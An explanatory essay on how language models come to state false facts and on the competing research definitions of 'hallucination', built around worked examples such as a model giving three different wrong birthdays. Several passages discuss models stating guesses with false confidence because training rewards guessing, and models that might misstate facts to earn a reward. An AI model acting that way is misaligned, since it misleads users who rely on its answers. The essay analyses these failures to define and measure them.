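# What counts as a hallucination in a large language model, and why it occurs without false training data

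## How a language model comes to state a fact

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and many people now ask them factual questions. Some of the answers are false but read just like the true ones. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model states something false as fact, such as a made-up date or a quotation attributed to someone who never said it, though their definitions of the word differ. Some of these falsehoods repeat mistakes in the text the model was trained on, but others appear nowhere in that text.

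In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking DeepSeek-V3, through the DeepSeek app on 11 May 2025, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told the model to give the day and month, and only "if you know". In three attempts, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three dates are wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Even a reader who doesn't know his birthday can tell that at least two are wrong, because the answers differ.

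Later models make the same kind of mistake. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what the letters PGGB stand for, as they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). None of the three models searched the web, and all gave wrong answers. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

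### From a question to a date

The network inside a chatbot processes text as *tokens*, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters. A separate piece of software first cuts the text into these tokens. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which can reach a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, puts the usual size at 50,000 to 200,000. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

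The network takes in the tokens of the question, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ is the *temperature*, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through a toy case. The text so far is "The dog chased", the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At temperature 1 the formula gives "cat" about two chances in three. A lower temperature sharpens that lead and a higher one flattens it:

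| Temperature | "cat" | "ball" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.864 | 0.117 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.659 | 0.242 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.304 | 0.194 |

(The paper gives a rougher 0.90 for "cat" at temperature 0.5.)

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called *sampling*. At temperature 1, it draws "ball" about one time in four. It adds the token to the end of the text and repeats the whole calculation on the longer text until it draws a special token that marks the end. The program could instead take the most probable token every time, but, as Barolo explains, this produces repetitive text, and most chatbots sample.

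This procedure does not separate true continuations from false ones. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) has an example in which a model should give "Berlin" the highest probability as the next token, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. If the sentence is about the present capital of Germany, "Bonn" and "Paris" are equally false, but both still have a nonzero probability. The model can mark them as bad answers only by making them unlikely.

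A birthday in the requested format takes a few rounds of the loop: one for the day, perhaps one for the hyphen, and one for the month. Each draw depends on the ones before it, so after drawing "15", the model computes the next probabilities from text that includes "15". The question was the same each time, so the three answers differ because of the draws.

Those differences mean more if the temperature was low. DeepSeek's model card for the March 2025 version of V3 gives the app's temperature as 0.3, at which "cat" would come up 96% of the time in the toy case. If the app still used that setting in May, and one date had been much more probable than the others, three draws would most likely have agreed. Their disagreement suggests that the probability was spread over many dates, with none much more probable than the rest, though three draws are too few to be sure.

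Albert Einstein's birthday, 14 March, appears in a great many texts, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get it wrong. When a model is asked for it, presumably almost all the probability goes to "14", and then to "03". But the program still scores the vocabulary, draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats, as it did for Kalai's birthday. It never compares the date with a record of birthdays. The finished answer doesn't show how close the probabilities of the possible tokens were, so "15-06" looks as definite as "14-03".

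### Where the probabilities come from

The scores depend on the network's *weights*, the adjustable numbers in its arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion of them. They start out random, and training sets them in two stages.

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text, which is called the *training corpus*. According to Barolo, developers typically draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, and add books, academic papers, computer code and Wikipedia. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the corpus of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, as web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. That corpus has 14.8 trillion tokens, about 22 for every weight, which is far more text than the weights could hold word for word. The date when collection stops is the *knowledge cutoff*. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was the end of September 2024.

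During pretraining, the model computes probabilities for the next token at each position in a stretch of the corpus. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose the corpus contains "The dog chased" and continues with "cat". The toy model gave "cat" a probability of 0.659, so the penalty is 0.42. If the text had continued with "car", to which the model gave only 0.099, the penalty would have been 2.31. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and it repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

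The method needs no human labels, because the answer it counts as right at each position is whatever token the writer put there. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, points out that no statement in the corpus is labeled true or false. The method treats a birthday in an encyclopedia and a birthday in a novel the same way.

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text and does little else. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it will continue with something that looks like a date. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in a quiz.

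*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. DeepSeek calls its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and the post-trained version DeepSeek-V3. Post-training for DeepSeek-V3 had two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, it generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the weights shift to make highly rated answers more probable. Kalai and his co-authors used the finished assistant, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. It still gave a date when they asked for one only "if you know". The network processes those three words as tokens like any others. They can make "I don't know" a more probable reply, but they do not trigger a search of the model's memory for the date.

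### Stored and retrieved knowledge

A language model has a "memory" only in a loose sense. Whatever it can report about Einstein without outside help is *stored* in its weights, as a by-product of the many small adjustments made during training, and nobody can read a list of birthdays directly from those weights. Alternatively, the information can be supplied along with the question, so that the model bases its answer on *retrieved* text.

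The second arrangement is simple, as DeepSeek's model card shows. When a user uploads a file, the software pastes the file's name and contents into the prompt above the user's question. For a web search, it pastes in the results, numbered by page, with the current date and a request to cite the pages by number. The model then runs the same loop as before on this longer text. If the text includes a page that gives the birthday, that page can push nearly all the probability onto the right tokens. The model can only take in a limited amount of text, called its *context window*, which is about 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.

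Tests of language models treat these two situations separately. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, for example, lists "closed-book" questions, which the model must answer from its weights alone, separately from reading comprehension questions, which come with a passage in the prompt. The base model's answers matched the expected ones 82.9% of the time on TriviaQA, a closed-book set of trivia questions, but 40.0% of the time on NaturalQuestions, which is also closed-book. Accuracy without a passage therefore depends heavily on what the questions are about. Including a passage does not guarantee a right answer either, since the same model scored 51.3% on the harder part of RACE, a reading test.

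The report on the birthday test mentions no document or search, so the model probably produced the three dates from its weights. A search might well have prevented the error if it had found a page with Kalai's birthday, but no such page exists for many private people.

### Claims, abstentions and calibration

The answer "15-06" makes one statement, which is false. Longer answers are harder to judge. When Kalai and his co-authors asked ChatGPT for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it replied with a title, a university and the year 2002. The title and year are wrong, and the university needs to be checked separately. Judging each *claim* is therefore more useful than judging the whole reply. A claim is the smallest part of an answer that a reader can judge true or false by itself, and ChatGPT's reply contains at least three.

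A model can also *abstain*, by saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to guess. OpenAI sorts responses to a question with a single right answer into correct answers, errors and abstentions. A hedged answer differs from an abstention because it still makes a claim, which can be false. In the PGGB test, ChatGPT first noted that the letters can stand for different things, but then gave its wrong expansion as one of the most common meanings.

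Some tests now score abstentions separately from errors. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a set of factual questions from many fields, scored so that a wrong answer earns less than an abstention. Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind it, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model on its *All evaluations* page, at 79%, which means the model answered wrongly or gave no answer on about one question in five.

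To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some signal of how likely it is to be right. The softmax probabilities could be that signal if they match how often the model is right. The usual comparison, which goes back to the statistician A. P. Dawid, is with a weather forecaster. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, about 80% of the days given an 80% chance, and so on for every other forecast. A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who announces 30% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

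A language model's calibration is easiest to check with multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token (A, B, C or D) and the probability the model gives that token is its confidence. Free-form answers are harder to check, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens that make the same claim. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore ask each question many times, group the replies by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If seven replies in ten mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model should be right on about 70% of the questions it answers with that confidence. Base models from several families came close to this when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models often did not, and neither did base models that wrote out their reasoning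 first. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise describes base models as reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and finds that post-training harms calibration even where it improves accuracy.

By that measure, the birthday test gives a rough indication of DeepSeek-V3's confidence. The model gave three different dates, so each reply forms its own group. Anyone who saw all three would distrust each of them. But an ordinary user asks once, gets one date, and has no sign that asking again would have produced a different one.

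Suppose a model states as fact that Kalai's birthday is 15 June, and the date is false. Is that enough to make the answer a hallucination, or does it also matter what the training corpus contained and what the user meant to ask? And if no text in the corpus gave that date as his birthday, where did it come from?

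## The rival definitions and what each one counts

Whether a false birthday makes an answer a hallucination depends on what the answer is compared with. Researchers have compared answers with a document in the prompt, the facts themselves and the training corpus, and an answer can pass one comparison and fail another. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) ask what a researcher who reports that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has measured, and whether the gain would carry over to a different kind of task. Readers can't answer either question unless the researcher states a definition.

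### Unsupported by the source

The term "hallucination" came to this field from computer vision, where it had a fairly positive sense. A program hallucinated when it sharpened a blurry picture or filled a gap in one with plausible detail. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes how the word came to mean a fault instead. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". Anyone who reads both languages can judge such a case by comparing the two texts, without knowing whether the original sentence is true.

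*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to summaries. It counts any span of words in a summary as a hallucination if the source document doesn't support it. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document don't count. The paper calls a hallucination *intrinsic* if it misrepresents material from the document and *extrinsic* if it adds material from elsewhere.

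One of their test documents is a BBC article about the choice of Zac Goldsmith as Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One program's summary describes Sadiq Khan as a former mayor, which is an intrinsic hallucination because the article presents him as Goldsmith's likely Labour rival. Another summary dates the election to 2016. The date is correct, but it is an extrinsic hallucination because the article never gives it.

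Maynez and colleagues had three annotators read each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and mark the words that the article didn't support. Four programs had written 2,000 of the summaries, and the other 500 were the introductory sentences that BBC journalists had written for the same articles. Counting only words that all three annotators marked, the researchers found hallucinations in 73.1% of the best program's summaries and in 76.9% of the journalists'. The journalists had presumably not made anything up, but they had included information that the rest of the article didn't repeat.

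A high rate on this measure therefore shows that summaries depart from their source text, which may or may not be a fault. In a second round, annotators who could look things up judged over 90% of the programs' extrinsic hallucinations to be wrong. That figure may be a little high, because a summary counted as factual only if all three annotators agreed, and the programs of 2020 were far weaker than current models. Maynez and colleagues do not object to a true addition that improves a summary, but they still call it a "factual" hallucination.

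Ji and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) shows that this definition doesn't account for omissions. Suppose a program has to say that a place is a restaurant, serves Italian food and has low prices. "An affordable veggie Italian restaurant" includes all three facts and adds a fourth. "A veggie restaurant" adds the same detail but leaves out the Italian food and the low prices. Both count as extrinsic hallucinations under the definition. Van Deemter would separate them by checking both whether the output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output. This works well for a program that has to express all of its input, but less well for a summary, which is supposed to leave things out.

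### False about the world

A question typed into a chatbot usually comes without a document, so the answer has no source to be faithful to. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) records that researchers working on large language models then stopped counting true statements that went beyond a source as hallucinations, and kept the term for non-factual statements and inventions that nobody can verify.

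The shortest definition comes from Kalai and colleagues, who call a hallucination a plausible falsehood. "Plausible" excludes gibberish, which current models rarely produce. "Falsehood" means that the output is judged against the facts, whether or not any text records them. Kalai's birthday, for example, is in autumn even if no web page mentions it. Their mathematical analysis counts a whole response as an error if it contains any falsehood, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with ten. They concede that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for long answers.

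*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) defines hallucination more broadly, to include output that departs from the user's input, from what the model wrote earlier, or from factual knowledge. Read literally, this definition has an odd result: if a chatbot gives a wrong date and then corrects it, the correction would also be a hallucination, because it departs from the earlier text.

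Judging a model's output against the facts requires someone to establish them. A record is usually enough for a birthday or a dissertation title. But facts also change after a model's knowledge cutoff, and a model without newer information can be wrong without having invented anything. For this second reason, some researchers instead compare the output with what the model has been given.

### Inconsistent with the training corpus

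*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training corpus or with its input, whether or not the output is factually accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a model whose knowledge ends in September 2023 says that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo in 2021. By the end of 2024 this is wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it isn't a hallucination because it agrees with the corpus. In another example, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The answer "Paris" is true but is a hallucination, because it contradicts the input. In a third, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that doesn't exist, and the model hallucinates by describing its "unique collections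 of novel" books.

They give two reasons for defining the term this way. First, establishing the truth requires an authority outside the model, and people may dispute that authority, while the corpus and the prompt are at least definite bodies of text. Second, hallucinations and outdated answers have different remedies. A model that abstains when it has no information will hallucinate less, but it won't know any more about the Paris Games. Giving it newer documents corrects the outdated answer.

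The argument about remedies is good, but the claim that the corpus is a more definite authority is weaker, because a corpus of web pages contradicts itself. Van Deemter points out that if all of a model's training data counts as its input, that input is inconsistent. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a test of whether an answer "follows from the corpus" would exclude nothing. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by not counting an answer as a hallucination if any part of the corpus supports it. This rule is workable but very lenient, because a corpus as large as DeepSeek-V3's must support many false claims, including common misconceptions that models repeat.

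"Inconsistent" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the corpus contradicts an answer, or only that the corpus doesn't contain it. The bookstore example shows that the second meaning is intended, since the description counts as a hallucination even if no text denies that Storyhouse exists. But under that meaning, a lucky guess is also a hallucination. If no text in the corpus gave Kalai's birthday and DeepSeek-V3 had guessed the right day in autumn, its answer would be a hallucination under this definition but correct under Kalai and colleagues' definition.

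Kalai and colleagues assume for their proofs that the training corpus contains only true statements. A false claim then can't be grounded in the corpus, so every falsehood is a hallucination under both definitions, and their results hold for both. Real corpora contain errors, so the definitions overlap only partially in practice.

Few people can search the corpus of a commercial model, so HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. One of its tests has short questions with answers in Wikipedia, another requires long answers on Wikipedia topics, and a third has questions about things that don't exist. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which uses all three, calls the stand-in an approximation that remains imperfect for long answers. For the short questions, a grader compares the answer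 with an encyclopedia, as a grader of factual accuracy would. The main difference is that HalluLens limits its questions to facts that the model has very probably had a chance to learn, or to things that no model could have learned.

### Two meanings of "extrinsic"

In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefined "extrinsic". In the older sense, an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the *source document* neither supports nor contradicts, and it may well be true. In HalluLens, it is a statement inconsistent with the *training corpus*. Kalai and colleagues define extrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the training data or external reality.

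These definitions can classify the date "2016" in the summary about Goldsmith differently. Maynez and colleagues treat it as a standard example of an extrinsic hallucination. In the newer sense, it is not extrinsic if the program's training text gave the year of the election. It might even be intrinsic, because HalluLens extends that word to content that the input doesn't support.

The definitions conflict even more sharply over text that a model has memorized. If a model recites someone's phone number from its training corpus, Ji and colleagues count this as a hallucination, because the number appears nowhere in the input. HalluLens does not count an answer as a hallucination if the corpus supports it and the model has no document to follow. Ziwei Ji, Yejin Bang and Pascale Fung co-wrote both papers.

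*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey that appeared half a year after HalluLens, still follows the older usage. It describes extrinsic hallucinations as additions that a reader can't verify against the source, and notes that they are often accurate. Readers therefore can't interpret a percentage of "extrinsic hallucinations" without knowing which reference the study used.

### A definition with the reference left open

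Liu and colleagues, who first posted their paper in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026, think these disputes have a common structure. Every definition presupposes some reference, so they propose to make the reference a variable and have researchers state its value. Their scheme has these parts:

- a *reference world* $W$, which fixes what is true for the task. It consists of possible states of the world, possible histories (such as instructions or earlier messages) and rules for which combinations can occur. In practice it may be a document, a database or a chessboard.
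- a *view* $V(W,x)$, the part of that world that the model can see when it receives the input $x$.
- a *conflict policy* $P$, which settles which source wins when two disagree.
- a *truth function* $T_{W,P}(x,c)$, which gives each claim $c$ the verdict true, false or unknown.

If $C(y)$ is the set of claims that a user can observe in the output $y$, then $y$ hallucinates with respect to $W$ and $P$ exactly when

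$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \ \text{ such that } \ T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

One false claim is enough. An unknown claim is not, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating claims that nobody can evaluate as hallucinations.

Under this rule, an answer can be a hallucination even if the model couldn't see the information that contradicts it. In one example, a model given no documents says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The answer is a hallucination because the prize records list Jon Fosse as the winner.

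The paper opens with a puzzle about Sherlock Holmes. The prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and the question of where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination, since it contradicts the source. One who works on general questions might call it correct. The reply makes two claims, and the verdicts depend on the reference world and the conflict policy:

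| Reference world | Which source wins | "is a fictional character" | "has no real address" | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage only | – | unknown | false | yes |
| General knowledge only | – | true | true | no |
| Both | the passage | true | false | yes |
| Both | general knowledge | true | true | no |

(A strict reader of the passage might mark "fictional" as false too, since only real people live in London. The last column would stay the same.)

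The model's input is the same in every row. In the rows where both sources count, the reference world is also the same, so the outcome depends only on the conflict policy. The two researchers therefore disagree about what the model's task was, not about Holmes or the model's answer. A user could settle that disagreement by adding "according to the passage" to the question.

A similar example from Liu and colleagues shows that the scheme still takes care to apply. A user says that Freedonia lies above New York and asks for its capital. A retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from the film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, that it lies on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people. Liu and colleagues mark the capital and its location as false but the population as unknown, reasoning that nobody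 knows the population within the fiction. This judges the capital by the real world and the population by the film. If both were judged by the same world, presumably either the population claim would also be false or the capital claim would be unknown.

Liu and colleagues also claim that their definition covers all the earlier ones, but "2016" is a difficult case. If the reference world is the BBC article, the article neither confirms nor contradicts the year, so the verdict is "unknown" and there is no hallucination. Maynez and colleagues, however, count the year as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues' definition can reproduce that result only with an extra rule that the article is complete, so that whatever it leaves out is false. They adopt a similar rule in their own summary example, where the article is "a complete and authoritative description". Applied to the Goldsmith article, the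 rule would make a true date false relative to $W$. That is consistent, but it stretches the meaning of "false", and a separate category for unsupported claims would be clearer.

For open questions about the world, no complete $W$ exists. Liu and colleagues recommend a limited substitute with a fixed date, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and accept that the test then measures agreement with the snapshot. Their proposal is therefore more a template for definitions than a fourth definition. Two researchers who fill it in differently will still get different counts, but they can see why the counts differ.

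### One answer under four definitions

What counts as a hallucination in ChatGPT's answer about Kalai's doctoral dissertation depends on the definition. GPT-4o, without a web search, answered that Kalai completed it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002 under the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The university is correct, but the year was 2001 and the title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. The invented title is close enough in subject to fool someone who knows the field. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek and Llama, which gave other titles and listed the university as Harvard and MIT, respectively.

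| Definition | The title | 2002 | Carnegie Mellon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported by the source (here, the question) | hallucination | hallucination | hallucination |
| False about the world | hallucination | hallucination | correct |
| Inconsistent with the training corpus | hallucination, unless some text gives this title | hallucination, unless some text gives this year | no hallucination, if some text names the university |
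| Unified, with the university's records as reference world | false | false | true |

The source-based definition works badly here because the user supplied only a question. The question supports none of the three claims, so the definition counts even the correct university as an extrinsic hallucination. If the user had pasted in the dissertation's title page, the definition would work well, because the model's title and year would contradict the page and its university would match. Ji and colleagues noticed that question-answering researchers tended to treat world knowledge as the source, which in effect turns this definition into the world-based one.

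Nobody outside OpenAI can fill in the row for the corpus-based definition with certainty, because the company has not published GPT-4o's corpus. Some web page may wrongly date the dissertation to 2002, in which case the year would not count as a hallucination under this definition, although it would still be wrong.

The unified definition classifies the claims the same way as the world-based one when the university's records are the reference world. The view contains only the question, and the conflict policy is that the records override what the model has stored. The formal rule then labels the whole answer a hallucination because of the title alone. Judging the claims separately is more informative because it shows that one of the three is right.

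For someone who wants to cite the dissertation, the useful definition of "hallucination" is a false claim that the model states as fact, judged claim by claim against a reference that anyone can name. What the corpus contained is important for explaining how the claim arose, but if the definition depended on it, people couldn't identify a hallucination until they had explained it.

### Whether the model's own state matters

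Under all four definitions, a judge needs only the output and something to compare it with to identify a hallucination. Some researchers think these definitions lump together errors that have little in common. The Oxford research group OATML complains in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that the word has come to cover "almost every kind of being wrong", though there is no reason to expect all these errors to share one mechanism.

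*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) defines a narrower category, *confabulation*, as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details, such as the random seed, the number that determines the program's random draws. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, although the instructions are identical. The paper distinguishes confabulations from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained those errors, from cases where it "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and from systematic failures of reasoning.

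Kalai's three birthdays fit the description. It's unclear whether the dissertation answer does, because the three titles came from different models, each sampled once. Someone would have had to ask ChatGPT again to find out whether its title was arbitrary. Confabulation is therefore a property of a model's behavior on a question over many attempts, and a reader can't establish it from one answer. The category also leaves out errors that may do more harm. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar says that the group's method won't catch a model that makes consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

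NIST, the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" much more broadly. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", including output that departs from the prompt or contradicts earlier statements. A misconception that a model repeats a thousand times in the same words would be a confabulation under NIST's definition but not under Farquhar and colleagues'. NIST reports that commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because the words attribute human characteristics to machines. "Confabulation" has much the same problem, since it comes from psychology, where it describes people who produce false memories without meaning to deceive. Researchers still use the narrow sense. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from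 April 2026, uses the word for answers that a model gives without sufficient knowledge and that vary from one attempt to the next. Liu and colleagues think it is too late to replace "hallucination" with any other term, and they are probably right. But "confabulation" in the narrow sense is useful as the name of one kind of hallucination, because anyone with access to the model can test for it.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object that "hallucination" suggests a failure of perception, when a language model perceives nothing and nothing special goes wrong in it when its output is false. They prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care what is true. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention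 to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which doesn't require that intention, and argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

Indifference to truth describes pretraining quite well, since the penalty depends on which token came next and never on whether the text was true. But "bullshit" has a serious drawback as a replacement for "hallucination", because it also applies to true answers. A model produces Einstein's birthday and Kalai's by the same procedure, so if one is bullshit, both are, and readers still need a word for the one that is wrong. The charge of indifference is also disputable, since the probabilities of a well-calibrated base model carry some information about truth. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that a thermometer carries information about the temperature without caring about it. That seems fair, but the dispute then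 depends on what it would take for a machine to care, which can't be settled by measuring false answers.

Lying requires even more of a speaker, who on the usual account must assert something they believe to be false, typically in order to deceive. Van Deemter suggests borrowing a formal logic of beliefs, desires and intentions to describe such cases. The logic also covers misleading statements that contain no falsehood. In an example he takes from other logicians, a man boasts of his permanent position at a company without mentioning that it is almost bankrupt. Everything he says is true, so a chatbot that did the same would not be hallucinating about the world, however badly it misled the user.

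Calling a false answer a lie requires some evidence of what the model would count as true, and the birthday test provides none. If DeepSeek-V3's probability was spread over many dates with no favorite, it had no belief for "15-06" to contradict. The case for calling it a lie would be stronger if a model reliably gave the right date in one setting and a wrong date in another where the wrong date earned a reward. Even then, the difference in behavior would be easier to show than an intention to deceive.

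A model can also make errors when it has what it needs to answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The question contains the word, so a missing fact can't explain the mistake, and they classify it as an intrinsic hallucination. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spells out the word and arrives at 1. Models also sometimes fail to give facts about the world that other tests show they hold. A person who reads "3" can't tell whether the model lacked the information or failed to use it. Restricting "hallucination" to the first case would therefore require finding out what the model held, and nobody has done that for most models and most questions.

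### Errors caused by incentives

Liu and colleagues' formal rule mentions only claims and a reference world, but their explanation of it also refers to the model's state. They distinguish errors in a model's picture of the world from *planning errors*, where the picture is right but the action is poor, and from *incentive errors*, where a model "may know it is uncertain" but has learned to sound confident regardless. They say their definition intentionally targets only errors in the picture.

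Under this rule, a planning error counts as a hallucination only if the model makes a false claim. A model that describes a chess position correctly and then picks a weak move has made no false claim, but it makes one if it says White can capture the black queen in one move when a pawn is in the way.

The explanation and the formal rule give different results for incentive errors. Suppose that DeepSeek-V3's probabilities were spread thinly over the calendar, and that post-training had made a guess more likely than "I don't know". Its internal picture would then accurately reflect its ignorance, and the false date, "15-06", would be an incentive error. That date would not be a hallucination under the explanation, but it would be one under the formal rule, because the claim is observable and false.

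Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues follow the formal rule. They allow that a model with a very good internal picture of the world can still hallucinate if it claims more than it can see, and that one with a flawed picture can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. A bluff implies a false world just as an honest mistake does, so their remark that hallucination concerns the world an output implies does not reconcile the passages. On that reading, the definition excludes only those incentive errors that state nothing false, such as a correct guess in an overconfident tone.

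The exclusion could be kept by also requiring the model's internal picture to be wrong, but this would make hallucinations much harder to label. Liu and colleagues want tests built on chess and other artificial worlds because a program can check every claim against the board and label it automatically. With the extra condition, each label would also require a measurement of the network's internal state. The condition would also leave out much of what Kalai and colleagues set out to explain, since they attribute the persistence of hallucinations to tests that reward guessing.

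It is simpler to keep the formal rule and treat incentives as one possible cause of the false claims it identifies. Guesses made under pressure to answer, confabulations and repeated misconceptions then all count as hallucinations, and researchers can separately investigate which kind each case is. The rule still requires judging each claim true or false, and no university record can settle a claim such as "Kalai's dissertation is his best work".

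## Opinions, open questions and ambiguous questions

A model that calls Kalai's dissertation his best work has therefore not hallucinated, however confident it sounds. Many answers mix judgements like this with claims that a record could settle, and others concern matters that experts still dispute. A reader can sort most of them by asking three questions about each part of an answer:

1. Is it a checkable claim, meaning one that evidence could show to be true or false?
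2. Does a reference that informed people accept settle the claim, and show it to be false?
3. Did the model present the claim as settled, and not as a guess or a story?

A claim is a hallucination if the answer is yes each time.

| Answer | Checkable claim? | Verdict of an agreed reference | Presented as settled? | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "*Moby-Dick* is the greatest American novel" | no | none | yes | no |
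| "Most reviewers in 1851 said so" | yes | false | yes | yes |
| "About 50 million people lived in the Americas in 1492" | yes | none, as historians disagree | yes | no |
| "Historians agree that it was about 50 million" | yes | false | yes | yes |
| "Solar power will supply most US electricity by 2036" | yes, but only later | none yet | yes | no |
| A story, written on request, in which Herman Melville meets a talking whale | only if read as fact | false if read as fact | no | no |
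| "The capital of Georgia is Atlanta" | yes | true of the US state | yes | no |

### Opinions and the evidence offered for them

People can give good reasons for ranking *Moby-Dick* first, but no document could prove that someone who prefers another novel is wrong. A claim about what reviewers thought can be checked, since anyone can collect the reviews of 1851 and count them. They were mixed, and the book became a classic only in the twentieth century. A model that cites those reviewers to support ranking the book first has therefore hallucinated its evidence, but not its judgement. The false evidence is also more likely to mislead, because a reader who disagrees with a ranking can ignore it, but an undecided reader may be persuaded by support that doesn't exist.

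A single sentence often contains both fact and judgement. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a program that uses a language model to extract checkable claims from longer answers. It drops "mind blowing" but keeps the number from a sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. It also discards advice, speculation and statements too general to check.

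Earlier tests had no such filter. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split an answer into short statements and calculated the share that a chosen source supports. Their method assumes that whether the source supports a statement is "undebatable". To try to meet this assumption, they chose biographies, reasoning that these contain few opinions. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and checked the statements against Wikipedia. Annotators could mark a statement as supported, not supported or irrelevant, but had no label for an opinion.

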